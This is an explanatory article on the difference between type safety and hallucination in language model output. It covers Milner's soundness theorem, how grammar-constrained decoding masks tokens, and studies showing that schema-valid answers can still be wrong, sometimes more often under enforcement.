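# Hallucination and type safety: whether a well-typed but wrong answer is a hallucination

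## What do "hallucination" and "type safety" mean?

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is false or unsupported content that a language model presents as if it were sound. A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it can produce false sentences as fluently as true ones. Chatbots have cited scientific papers that do not exist. In a case that a Canadian tribunal decided in 2024, Air Canada's chatbot had described a discount rule for bereaved travellers that the airline did not have. This is a working definition, and researchers dispute the exact one, including whether every false output counts.

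Type safety is a concept from programming language theory that predates today's language models by decades. It guarantees that a program the type checker accepts will not produce the errors that the type system excludes. The term had little to do with hallucination until developers began connecting language models to ordinary software, which needs data in a fixed format. Companies then built tools that force a model's output into the required format, and some developers say these tools remove hallucinations. Whether that description is fair depends on how broadly each term is defined.

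### An invoice and a schema

Suppose a company receives an invoice for 412.50 euros. A language model reads the invoice and passes the total to an accounting program, which adds it to the month's other bills.

A type is a kind of value, such as number, text or truth value, and it determines which operations make sense on a value. The accounting program can only add numbers, such as 412.50. Adding the text "412.50 euros" to a number makes no sense, because the text is a row of characters. Some languages allow this anyway, and Brown University's *Safety and Soundness* explains that the result then depends on how the machine stores text.

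When data passes between programs, developers usually write down the expected types in a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and allowed values that the data must have. A common format for the data is JSON, which consists of named fields and their values, and a common language for the schemas is JSON Schema. For the invoice, this would do:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": { "total": { "type": "number" } },
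  "required": ["total"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The output must have exactly one field, called "total", and its value must be a number. According to the JSON Schema reference pages, "number" covers both whole numbers and decimals. A number written as text fails the check, as the examples in the JSON Schema handbook show.

An output is well-typed if it passes every check of the type system or schema in force, and malformed if it does not. A wrong answer is an output whose content is incorrect for the input, whatever its format. Since neither property settles the other, the model's output can fall into any of four cells:

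| | Well-typed | Malformed |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 412.50 | "412.50 euros" as text |
| **Wrong** | 421.50 | "421.50 euros" as text |

A program can quickly tell the columns apart using only the output and the schema, but telling the rows apart also requires the invoice. The invoice is the reference, meaning what the output is judged against, and the schema doesn't contain it. A stricter schema would not help much. If the company required a total between 0 and 10,000 with at most two decimal places, 421.50 would still pass.

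The errors also have different consequences. The text "412.50 euros" will probably stop the accounting program, and a programmer can fix the problem with a line of code that removes the last word. The program will accept the number 421.50 and record it. The company then overpays by nine euros, and nobody finds out until someone compares the entry with the invoice.

### What could not "go wrong"

The best-known sentence about type safety, that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong", comes from the computer scientist Robin Milner's *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* (1978). Milner meant something far narrower than the promise of correct results that the sentence seems to make.

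Milner proved his theorem for a very small programming language called Exp. His mathematical description of Exp assigns a value to every program. One possible value, "wrong", stands for a failure that the machine would detect while the program runs. Exp has only two such failures. One occurs when the condition of an "if" is not a truth value, and the other when a program applies something that is not a function, such as the number 7. Siek (2017), in *Revisiting "well-typed programs cannot go wrong"*, also uses "wrong" to mean a type error at run time.

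The argument itself is short. Each type picks out a set of values, and "wrong" belongs to none of these sets. Milner goes through the six forms that an expression in Exp can take and shows for each of them that the computed value has the type which the rules assign to the expression, provided that the variables in it hold values of the right types. In symbols, with τ for a type:

- if *e* is well-typed with type τ, then value(*e*) has type τ;
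- "wrong" has no type;
- therefore value(*e*) ≠ "wrong".

The theorem does not cover whether a program computes what the programmer wanted. The function that doubles a whole number and the function that squares it have the same type, so a programmer who writes one while meaning the other gets a well-typed program and wrong results. The theorem also does not guarantee that the program produces a result. In Milner's model, a computation that never finishes has every type, so an endless loop can satisfy the theorem.

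By 1978, the type checker for ML, the larger language for which Milner had developed the theory, had been in use for nearly two years. He called it a filter that traps "a significant proportion of programming errors", but conceded that it also rejected some useful programs. One of his examples takes two lists with different types of entries and reverses both, using a reversing function that it receives as an argument. The checker rejects this program even though it makes perfect sense. The "right but malformed" cell of the invoice table therefore has a counterpart in the original theory, since a type check can reject good programs as well as let bad ones through.

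Later proofs used a different method but established much the same guarantee. In *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness*, Wright and Felleisen (1994) treated running a program as a series of rewriting steps and showed that the steps preserve its type. Textbooks now split the proof into two theorems, "preservation" and "progress". In *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness*, Timany, Krebbers and colleagues (2024) credit this simplification to Robert Harper. Preservation means that a well-typed program is still well-typed after each step. Progress means that a well-typed program that has not finished can always take another step, so it never gets stuck on a senseless operation.

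An arithmetic example from Brown University illustrates this. The expression 5 + (2 * 3) has the type number. It becomes 5 + 6 and then 11, and the type is number at every step. If the programmer writes 5 + (2 + 3) by mistake, the expression becomes 5 + 5 and then 10, again with the type number at every step. Progress and preservation both hold, even though the answer is wrong.

Type safety guarantees "well-defined behavior when executed", as Timany and colleagues put it. They consider the standard version of the theorem rather weak even for that purpose, partly because it applies only to programs that are well-typed from end to end. Many languages let programmers switch off the checks in places, and the theorem does not cover programs that do so. Brown University says that safety "does not at all ensure that computations will be correct". It ensures that they are meaningful, and a total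 of 421.50 is meaningful whether or not it is correct.

### How the two ideas became mixed

In August 2024 OpenAI released Structured Outputs. A developer supplies a schema, and the system makes the model's output fit by blocking every token that would violate the schema, a technique called constrained decoding. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), the new model scored 100% with the feature on the company's tests with complex schemas. The tests measured whether the outputs matched the schemas, not whether the values were true.

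OpenAI's developer guide says that with the feature, developers need not worry about the model leaving out a required field "or hallucinating an invalid enum value". The first benefit it then lists is "Reliable type-safety". The guide therefore treats hallucination as something that type safety prevents.

JSON Schema's *Enumerated and constant values* describes an enum (short for "enumeration") as a finite set of acceptable values for a property. The company with the invoice might add a currency field to its schema that allows only EUR, USD and GBP. A model that filled in "Euros" or "doubloons" would then produce an invalid enum value.

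These two mistakes fail the same check but have little else in common. "Euros" is the right currency spelled the wrong way, which is a formatting error. "Doubloons" is an invention, so the word "hallucination" fits it much better. OpenAI's phrase covers both. Blocking "doubloons" doesn't make the answer right, because the model still has to fill the field with one of the three permitted codes. If it picks USD, the output passes the check even though the currency on the company's bill is wrong.

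Further down, the same guide uses "hallucination" to mean content that the model makes up to satisfy the schema, whereas at the top it means a breach of the schema. OpenAI warns that the model will always try to adhere to the schema, and that this "can result in hallucinations" when the input is unrelated to the schema. For example, if somebody uploads a holiday photograph instead of an invoice, the schema still requires a number, and the model may well supply one.

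One of the guide's examples illustrates the problem, apparently by accident. In it, a model must extract a research paper's title, authors, abstract and keywords. The input in the Python version is "Attention Is All You Need", but the example response describes a paper on quantum algorithms for interstellar navigation by a Dr. Stella Voyager and two colleagues. The mismatch is surely left over from an older version of the page and not a model's failure. Still, as an answer to the Python input, the response would pass every check in the schema even though all four fields would be wrong.

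OpenAI does not claim that typed output is true. The guide says Structured Outputs "can still contain mistakes", and OpenAI's 2024 announcement mentioned errors within the values, such as a wrong step in an equation. The term "type-safety" is also defensible, because in the guide it applies to the developer's own program, which can read the output into a matching type without first checking the format. The accounting program can rely on getting a number, but not on that number being the one on the invoice. A developer who reads only the opening lines of the guide could easily miss that difference.

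### Three claims

People who connect types with hallucination can mean quite different things by it, and the invoice helps to separate them.

The strongest claim is that typed output cannot hallucinate. On this view, the wrong total 421.50 is not a hallucination, because it passes the schema. Defenders of the claim can narrow "hallucination" until it means little more than "malformed", which makes the claim true but not very interesting. Or they can point to types much stricter than "number" that would rule out the wrong total itself. That would be a real achievement, and the places to look for it are compilers and machine-checked proofs. For ordinary schemas, OpenAI's own warning about unrelated inputs counts against the claim.

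A more modest claim is that type checks remove one kind of hallucination but not others. This is probably the most charitable reading of OpenAI's promise about enums. The check removes "doubloons" but leaves 421.50, which is a hallucination of some other kind. This claim depends on why "doubloons" counts as a hallucination. If it counts because it is not on the list, then "Euros" is also a hallucination, even though it is correct. If it counts because it is false, then the list is irrelevant to the definition, and the check catches a hallucination only when it also breaks the format.

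The remaining claim is that any wrong output is a hallucination, whatever its format. This covers the whole bottom row of the table, both the number 421.50 and the text "421.50 euros", but not "412.50 euros", which is only malformed. The advantage is that the definition doesn't depend on types. But it may be too broad to be of much use, because it groups two swapped digits, which look more like a copying slip, with an invented court case.

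## What does a type or schema check guarantee?

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise type safety. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Structured outputs* offers "Guaranteed field types and required fields", and Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) promises responses that adhere to a specific schema. Anthropic attributes its guarantee to constrained decoding, which OpenAI also uses.

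### Blocking tokens, step by step

For each token it generates, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A sampler then picks a token according to those probabilities. Constrained decoding acts between the scoring and sampling steps.

The preparation happens before the model writes anything. Software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that spell out which strings are acceptable. For the invoice, a simplified grammar that ignores negative numbers and optional spaces would be:

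```
output ::= '{"total": ' number '}'
number ::= digits | digits '.' digits
digits ::= digit | digit digits
digit  ::= '0' | '1' | ... | '9'
```

The rule for "digits" refers to itself, so four short rules cover numbers of any length. *XGrammar-2* (2026) explains that most constrained decoding methods use context-free grammars like this one.

The software then compiles the grammar into an automaton, a machine that reads text from left to right and tracks its position in the rules. Nested data also requires a stack, which records the unfinished rules. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) describes a construction in which the machine stores a return address whenever one rule calls another and returns to that address when the called rule ends.

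While the model writes, the same loop runs for every token:

1. The automaton determines which tokens would leave a text that can still become an acceptable output.
2. The software sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero. This is the mask.
3. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. The sampler picks one of the remaining tokens.

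If *p* is the model's probability for a token and *A* is the set of tokens that survive the mask, the rescaled probability is

*q*(token) = *p*(token) / (sum of *p* over all tokens in *A*).

For the invoice, the mask blocks "The" at the start, so the model cannot begin with "The total is". After `{"total": `, the mask allows only digits. After `412.50`, it allows another digit or the closing brace, but not "euros". After the brace, it allows only the marker that ends the output. The mask allows both "1" and "2" after the 4, so the choice between 412.50 and 421.50 depends on the model's own probabilities, not on the mask.

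In real systems, a model's tokens rarely line up with the symbols of a grammar. One token may contain a quotation mark, a colon and a digit. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes a method that compares the vocabulary with the grammar in advance, so that the software can quickly find the tokens the grammar allows. The software also needs the model's probabilities at every step, so the provider of a closed model has to build the technique in. In 2023, OpenAI did not give outside developers access to these probabilities, and *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) therefore ruled out using the technique with OpenAI's models.

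### Soundness and completeness

Alpay and Senturk give a short proof that the loop works. The mask allows a token only if the resulting text can still become acceptable, and it allows the end marker only if the text is already acceptable. Any output that reaches the end marker is therefore well-typed. They also prove that the mask depends only on which outputs the grammar accepts, so two grammars that accept the same outputs block the same tokens, even if one makes the software much slower.

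*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives general definitions that also cover constraints too complicated for a grammar. A constraint is a test that a finished string passes or fails. A partial text is completable if at least one continuation passes the test. A monitor is a program that checks partial texts during generation.

- A monitor is sound if every partial text that it accepts is completable.
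- A monitor is complete if it accepts every completable text.
- Constrained decoding is sound if every output that it produces satisfies the constraint.
- Constrained decoding is complete if it can return every output that satisfies the constraint, with a probability above zero.

One of their examples asks for a sum of odd integers whose total is even. If the model has written "1+2", the next token cannot be "+", because the sum would then contain the even number 2. But it can be another "2", since the model may go on to write "1+221". An unsound monitor might accept "1+2+", which no continuation can make valid, while an incomplete monitor might reject "1+2" and so rule out a valid answer.

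Decoding can be sound even if the monitor is not. In Nagy and colleagues' algorithm, the software also tests the finished string, so a monitor that accepts too much wastes time but lets no bad output through. A monitor for a context-free grammar can be both sound and complete, but types in a programming language are harder to check. For example, `1 + myString` looks like a type error, but the model could continue it to `1 + myString.length`, which adds two numbers. No checker can be both sound and complete for the type-safe decoding problem that Nagy and colleagues study, so they use a complete one together with the final test.

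"Complete" here means that the decoder can return every output the constraint allows, including wrong ones. The word can misleadingly suggest that the method finds every right answer. Under the invoice schema, a complete decoder must be able to return 421.50 for an invoice of 412.50, because 421.50 is a number.

### When the guarantee lapses

The proof applies only to outputs that reach the end marker. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that the guarantee is about the decoding procedure, "not about termination or semantic correctness of the generated program". Milner's theorem doesn't guarantee termination either, since a well-typed program that loops forever still satisfies it.

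In practice, a limit on the number of tokens cuts off long outputs. If the model hits the limit halfway through the total, the accounting program receives `{"total": 41`, which is not valid JSON. OpenAI also warns about its older JSON mode, which enforces JSON syntax but no particular schema. If the developer forgets to ask for JSON in the prompt, the model may produce whitespace until it reaches the limit. JSON allows whitespace between the parts of an object, so the output breaks no syntax rule until it is cut off. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) describes a mask that, to prevent truncation, also blocks tokens from which the model could not finish within its remaining budget.

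OpenAI's models also sometimes refuse a request for safety reasons, and a refusal does not have to fit the schema. It arrives in a separate field called "refusal", which the developer's program must check for. A content filter can stop an output partway too.

Finally, the guarantee covers only the schema features the provider supports. OpenAI accepts a subset of JSON Schema, with at most 10 levels of nesting and 1,000 enum values, and every field must be required. For fine-tuned models, which developers have trained further on their own examples, OpenAI does not support minimum and maximum values. A company that wanted such a model to return a total between 0 and 10,000 would have to check the range itself. It would learn this from the error OpenAI returns for unsupported schemas.

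The schema may also not match the program that reads the output. If a programmer renames "total" to "amount" in the accounting program but forgets to change the schema, every output will pass the check, but the program won't find the number. To prevent this, OpenAI recommends generating the schema from the program's type definitions, or the reverse.

A program can detect most of these failures, such as an incomplete output or a refusal, without knowing the right answer. It cannot detect the next failure this way.

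### A ticket that is on hold

Suppose a repair company uses a language model to read customer correspondence and record the status of each support ticket. One ticket is on hold because the customer is waiting for a spare part. The developer who wrote the schema thought of only two statuses, "open" and "closed".

To keep the arithmetic simple, let each status be a single token. The model reads the correspondence well and gives "on hold" a probability of 0.7:

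| Status | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| "on hold" (true) | 0.7 | 0 |
| "open" | 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.3 ≈ 0.67 |
| "closed" | 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.3 ≈ 0.33 |

The model would have been right in 70% of runs without the schema, but with it every output is well-typed and wrong. The software has no bug, and the decoding is sound and complete. The developer made the mistake when writing the list of statuses.

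Rescaling also hides the problem. The model gave "open" a probability of only 0.2, but rescaling raises it to 0.67, which looks like a moderately confident answer. Anyone who sees only the rescaled figures can't tell that the mask discarded 70% of the probability.

The developer could add "on hold" to the list. The model would then be right in 70% of runs and wrong in 30%, so the schema would permit the right answer without ensuring it. The developer could also allow an empty value, which OpenAI's schemas support, and instruct the model to use it when no status fits. The model could then abstain, but the schema would not force it to.

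### Why a fixed schema cannot exclude wrong answers

For most questions, even a careful developer cannot write a schema that accepts only right answers, for reasons unrelated to language models.

Let *S* be the set of outputs that the schema accepts, and assume that *S* is not empty. For an input *x*, let *C*(*x*) be the set of correct outputs. In the ticket example, *S* contains "open" and "closed" while *C*(*x*) contains only "on hold", so the sets do not overlap.

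Now take two inputs, *x* and *y*, that share no correct answer in *S*. In symbols:

*S* ∩ *C*(*x*) ∩ *C*(*y*) = ∅.

Then every member of *S* is wrong for at least one of the two inputs. If a member of *S* were correct for both *x* and *y*, it would belong to all three sets, but the three sets have no common member.

A schema that ignores the input can't exclude every wrong answer to a question whose answer varies with the input. For example, a model might read the totals from two invoices, one for 412.50 euros and the other for 98 euros. The schema accepts the same numbers for both invoices, and any number it accepts is wrong for at least one of them. Tightening the schema does not help. A schema that accepts only 412.50 would be perfect for the first invoice but would force a wrong answer for the second.

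The argument has two exceptions, but neither is much use to a developer. First, if all of a company's suppliers bill in euros, a currency field that accepts only "EUR" will always be right, but the company doesn't need a model to fill it in. Second, if an answer such as "unknown" counts as correct for every input, the two invoices share a correct answer and the premise fails. A schema that accepted only "unknown" would then never let a wrong answer through, but it would never allow a total either. If the schema also accepts numbers, wrong totals are possible again.

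To guarantee right answers, the set of acceptable outputs has to depend on the input. Write it as *S*(*x*). The requirement is then

*S*(*x*) ⊆ *C*(*x*) for every input *x*,

and *S*(*x*) must not be empty if the system is to answer at all. This is a demanding condition, because whoever writes the constraint must already know enough about each input to rule out every wrong answer to it.

Constraints that depend on the input can help even when they don't meet the condition, as Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Meta-Ctrl* with plans for household robots. With a constraint on syntax alone, a small model's plans failed at all 100 tasks. With constraints that also tracked the state of the room, such as whether the dishwasher was open, all 100 plans could now run to completion, but only 47 achieved the goal.

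The argument about *S* and *C*(*x*) shows only that wrong answers remain possible, not that they are common. A very good model might return the right total for every invoice even under the loosest schema, but that accuracy would come from the model rather than the schema.

### Masking is not conditioning

When a schema accepts both right and wrong answers, the outcome depends on their probabilities. It would be natural to assume that masking leaves the model's preferences among well-typed outputs as they were. If the model would produce one well-typed output twice as often as another without the schema, it should do the same with the schema. Statisticians call this conditioning on the output being well-typed. For an output *w* in *S*, the conditional probability is

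*Q*(*w*) = *P*(*w*) / (sum of *P* over all outputs in *S*),

where *P* is the model's probability for a whole output rather than a single token.

In the ticket example, masking and conditioning agree because each status is a single token. "Open" is twice as likely as "closed" both before and after the mask. With longer outputs the two can differ, since the mask checks only whether a token *can* lead to a well-typed output, not how likely the model is to produce one after that token. *GrammarRL* (2026) calls each decision "local".

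Suppose the developer now adds a third status, "on-site visit", but still forgets "on hold". The model begins with "on" in 70% of runs, as before. After "on", it would continue with "hold" 99% of the time and with "-site visit" 1% of the time. The mask allows "on" because a permitted status begins with it. It then blocks "hold", so the model has to continue with "-site visit".

| Status | Without a schema | Masking | Conditioning |
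|---|---|---|---|
| "on hold" (true) | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| "on-site visit" | 0.007 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| "open" | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| "closed" | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Without a schema, the model would have answered "on-site visit" in 7 of 1,000 runs. Masking makes it the most frequent answer, so the company may send a technician to somebody who only needs a spare part. Conditioning would mostly produce "open", which is also wrong but probably does less damage.

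In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed the same effect in a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and five-digit binary strings that start with 1. The model picked 0 and 1 about equally often as the first digit, and after a 0 the mask forced it to complete 00000. Only 30% of the outputs now ended in 1. Masking made the model less likely to give a right answer, even though the grammar accepts eight strings that end in 1.

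*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this example in which the model chooses every digit by a fair coin toss. The grammar accepts 17 strings, all equally likely under the model, so conditioning gives 00000 a probability of 1/17. Masking gives it 1/2, because the first coin toss determines whether the output is 00000.

Park and colleagues also derive the correction that would turn masking into conditioning. At each step, the software should multiply a token's probability by the chance that the model, writing freely from that point on, would end up with an acceptable output. They call this chance "expected future grammaticality" and write it as *c*:

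*Q*(next token) ∝ *P*(next token) × *c*(text so far + next token).

Masking in effect replaces *c* with 1 whenever *c* is above zero. In the ticket example with three permitted statuses, *c* is 0.01 after "on" and 1 after "open" or "closed". The products are 0.007, 0.2 and 0.1, and rescaling them gives the last column of the table. If *c* is the same for all surviving tokens, it cancels out and masking causes no distortion at that step. Alpay and Senturk prove bounds on the distortion that depend on how widely *c* varies among the surviving tokens.

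Unfortunately, computing *c* exactly means adding up the probabilities of all acceptable continuations, and their number grows exponentially with length. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that no shortcut works in general, unless some famously hard counting problems are easy after all. Their proof starts with a logical formula that has *m* true-or-false variables. They construct an artificial model that writes *m* random bits, one for each variable. If these values make the formula true, the model writes the end marker straight away, and otherwise it writes another token first. The probability that the output has exactly *m* + 1 tokens, counting the end marker, is then

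(number of solutions of the formula) / 2<sup>*m*</sup>.

Anyone who could compute this probability could count the solutions, which is a standard example of a problem with no known fast method. This result concerns the worst case, and some constraints are easy, such as one that fixes only the first few words.

Software can sample exactly from the conditional distribution without computing *c* by letting the model write freely and discarding malformed outputs until it gets a well-typed one. This is far too slow if the model rarely produces the right format by chance. Park and colleagues therefore proposed an algorithm that starts as ordinary masking and improves its estimate of *c* with every sample. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that this algorithm can need thousands of samples before it begins to converge, which makes it impractical for most purposes.

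Özgü and colleagues approximated *c* with less computation. They sampled 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the model for each grammar, recorded which ones were well-typed, and trained a small additional model to estimate *c* from the position in the grammar and the next token. Averaged over their grammars, the fullest versions came four to five times closer to the conditional distribution than masking did, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. However, they measured closeness against the model's own distribution, so a model that gives 421.50 a higher probability than the true total will still do so after the correction.

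## How often are well-typed answers wrong, and can a schema make them wrong?

In experiments that score format and content separately, the share of well-typed answers that are wrong is close to zero in some and 89% in one. The rate depends on the task, the model and how the researchers score the answers. To find out whether the schema itself adds errors, researchers have to give the same model the same tasks with and without it.

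### Small models on simple tasks

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The 14 tasks included reading a receipt, writing data that fits a given schema and calling functions. In a function call, or tool call, the model names a function for another program to run and supplies its input values, called arguments.

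Each model did every task once without constraints and once with each of two libraries for constrained decoding, Outlines and XGrammar. Chavan checked whether each of the 210 outputs fitted its schema and separately scored the accuracy of its content. For receipts and similar documents, content accuracy was the share of fields that matched the expected values. For function calls, half of the score depended on choosing the right functions and half on including the required arguments.

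| Model | Well-typed without constraints | Content accuracy without constraints | With Outlines | With XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 0.871 | 0.929 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 0.771 | 0.929 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 0.777 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 0.929 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Both libraries made every output well-typed. Content accuracy also rose for four of the five models, and the fifth had no room to improve. With XGrammar, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model was much more accurate than the unconstrained 3-billion-parameter one. The larger model also improved with XGrammar and stayed slightly ahead when both used it.

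Chavan concludes that a "semantic gap" remains after the format is fixed and that it depends on model size, but the evidence is thin. The largest remaining gap, Qwen3-0.6B's, seems to come from a single task that required searching the web and then sending an e-mail. The model requested only the search and scored 0.2. Its output passed the schema, which required at least one function call. If the model got full marks on the other 13 tasks, its average with XGrammar would be (13 + 0.2) / 14 = 0.943, the figure in the table.

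Some of the improvement in content accuracy comes from better formatting. On the receipt task, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini wrote prices as text, such as "4.98", or put a dollar sign in front. Their content accuracy on this task rose from 0 without constraints to 1 with them. The price "4.98" is correct but malformed, like "412.50 euros" in the invoice table. By the same arithmetic as before, this task accounts for both models' entire gain with XGrammar.

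How text was scored also made a large difference. At first Chavan required an exact match, so "TechCorp Inc" was wrong if the expected value was "TechCorp Inc." with a period. Ignoring capitals, spaces and some punctuation removed 10 of the 23 apparent errors, so the scoring had caused over 40% of them. A lenient rule can also hide errors. If it removes periods from numbers too, 412.50 and 41250 become identical. Because the function-call score depends only on whether an argument is present, Llama-3.2-1B got full marks for an e-mail whose entire body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

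Chavan supplied expected values for only six of the 14 tasks, and each model did each task once per condition. The experiment is good evidence that constrained decoding fixes the format of small models' output, but much weaker evidence about how often their well-typed answers are wrong.

### Copying flight data

Long tables are a harder test of content, even when the model only has to copy them. *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, Hoang's study for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, used 50 queries from a travel assistant that real customers use. The assistant had already retrieved the right flights from two commercial data services, and Hoang scored the model's output against a saved copy of those results. The model received only the list of flights and a fixed instruction to present it, without the traveller's question, so any wrong time or missing row was an error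 in presenting the data.

Hoang ran every query under four conditions:

- **Markdown:** The model wrote the flights in Markdown, a simple markup for formatted text.
- **JSON block:** The model wrote them as a block of JSON.
- **Native schema:** The model wrote them through the provider's own schema feature.
- **Bypass:** The program sent the flight data to the user's screen through a separate typed channel, so the model never wrote them at all.

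On average, the native schema was no more accurate than Markdown. In all three conditions in which the model wrote the data, 87% to 89% of the field values were right, and Hoang could not distinguish the conditions. They differed only on the longest lists, where the native schema still delivered a result but took 1.5 times as long, while the failures in the other two formats were rows missing without warning and broken connections. The bypass scored 100% because of its design.

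A follow-up, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026), compared two versions of the same assistant in longer conversations. In one, the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives all the flight records. When the traveller asks for "only afternoon departures", it picks out the matching flights and writes them through an output schema. In the other, the model only translates the request into filter settings, and an ordinary program selects and delivers the flights. The second version did better. Hoang works for AwardWise, the company behind the assistant, which uses that version.

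Hoang ran 24 conversations three times each and scored 339 replies per version. When the model wrote the tables itself, 45.7% of the replies were fully right, compared with 92.3% in the version with the filter program. For two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap was about 50 and 56 percentage points, respectively.

These figures depend on a strict scoring rule. Hoang matches each flight by number, date and source, and compares up to 15 fields. One wrong field makes the reply incorrect, and a missing row reduces its score to zero. This makes sense for a traveller, who may never learn that a flight was missing. With partial credit, the model that wrote its own tables scored 82.7% and the other version 98.2%. Most of the data was right, even though most tables contained a mistake.

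The length of the table mattered most. Hoang asked the same question about the first 5, 10 or more rows of the same flight list. The share of correct replies fell from 83% with 5 rows to 6% with 100, while the filter program was right in all 93 runs. Stronger models stayed accurate on longer tables. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell sharply before 10 rows, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's held up to at least 198. A schema for a list of flights accepts 5 rows or 100, so an error rate for schema-checked output means little without the amount of output.

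Hoang concedes that the comparison does not isolate copying. The model that wrote the tables also had to filter the flights, which the program did in the other version. Some of the wrong replies may therefore copy the wrong flights accurately.

### Tool calls with wrong arguments

When a model calls a tool, it usually has to work out the arguments from what a user said, and a wrong argument can still be well-typed. *BioTool* (2026), a dataset of biomedical tool calls, gives the example of "blastp" in place of "tblastn". Both are real programs for searching biological sequences, but blastp compares proteins with proteins, while tblastn compares proteins with translated DNA or RNA. A schema that lists the available programs would accept either.

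*BioTool* reports that GPT-5.1 failed on 28.9% of the test set by making calls with at least one wrong value. The error categories overlap, so some of these calls may also have lacked a required argument or included an extra one, and 28.9% is not necessarily the share of calls that were well-typed but wrong.

In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted type errors separately from wrong values. They wrote 256 conversations with four tasks each, based on patterns in real user logs, and people checked the correct tool calls by hand. No model completed all four tasks in more than 15% of the conversations. They analysed the errors of 16 models in detail. Arguments of the wrong type made up 1.1% to 3.5% of each model's errors, and wrong values made up 6.5% to 14.8%. For every model, wrong values were at least two and a half times as common as wrong types.

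These are shares of the errors, not of all calls, so they don't show how often a call passes the type check but is wrong. They do suggest that a perfect type check would have removed only a small part of the failures. Most of the other errors were in choosing what to do, such as calling the wrong tool or repeating a call, rather than in filling in the arguments. The models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, and newer ones may do better.

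Other benchmarks divide errors differently. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) has an error category for calls with the correct tool and format but wrong values, such as swapped identities or wrong dates. Oddly, the category also includes values of the wrong type. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), which tests models on office workflows, reports that the most common semantic error is a wrong value from a fixed list. In one case, a model created a task but failed to set its type to "checklist", so the company's system contained the wrong kind of task.

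### Does the schema cause errors?

So far, a schema merely fails to prevent mistakes. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested whether it can also cause them. The tax is the accuracy that a model loses when software enforces a format, on the same problems:

tax = max(0, accuracy without enforcement − accuracy with enforcement).

The formula never goes below zero, so a model that gains from the schema has a tax of zero. Ray reports the gain separately.

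The main experiment gave 1,000 short problems to three models with at most 1.7 billion parameters each. In a typical problem, someone adds red balls to a box of red and blue balls and removes some blue ones, and the model has to work out how many balls are left. In one condition, the models were only prompted for JSON. In another, constrained decoding enforced a schema with room for the answer but not for any working.

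| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Well-typed | 61.5% | 100% |
| Right, even if malformed | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right and well-typed | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong and well-typed | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The second row shows that the models found the right answer less often with the schema, a loss of 8.7 percentage points. But for a program that can only read well-typed output, the third row is the one that matters, and the loss there is one point. Without enforcement, many of the right answers were in malformed JSON, which the program would have rejected.

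The last row shows most of the damage. Enforcement made the malformed outputs well-typed, but nearly all of the additional well-typed outputs were wrong. It also removed the signal that had let the program detect an error in almost four out of ten cases and ask the model again.

This also explains most of the apparent conflict with Chavan, who found that constraints made similarly small models more accurate. Chavan gave no credit for a correct price in the wrong format, so fixing the format raised the content score. Ray's accuracy score includes right answers even if they are malformed, so fixing the format could not raise it. The tasks also differ, since reading a price off a receipt takes little reasoning, but even a simple sum can be hard for a very small model that has to answer without writing down the steps. On Ray's arithmetic problems, the share of right answers fell from 32.2% to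 5.3% with constraints.

The schema did not reduce every model's accuracy. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters lost 11.9 and 20.0 points, and a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion, which Ray tested separately, lost 15.3. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion, became more accurate with the schema because it wrote JSON so poorly without it. Its accuracy also changed when Ray switched serving programs, while the results of the two smaller Qwen models stayed much the same.

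All the models that lost accuracy in the main comparison come from one family, and none has more than 3 billion parameters. Ray explicitly makes no claim about how the effect changes with model size.

#### A meeting that lasts three hours

In Ray's calendar test, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries with a date, time, duration, attendee and topic. When the prompt just asked for JSON, 91.5% of the entries were right, compared with 48.0% when software enforced the schema. All the outputs were well-typed in both cases, so format repair can't have affected the comparison.

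Of the 104 wrong entries with the schema enforced, 102 had only the duration wrong. One request was for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. The model returned the right date, time, attendee and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes. That value was valid because the schema required a whole number of at least 1.

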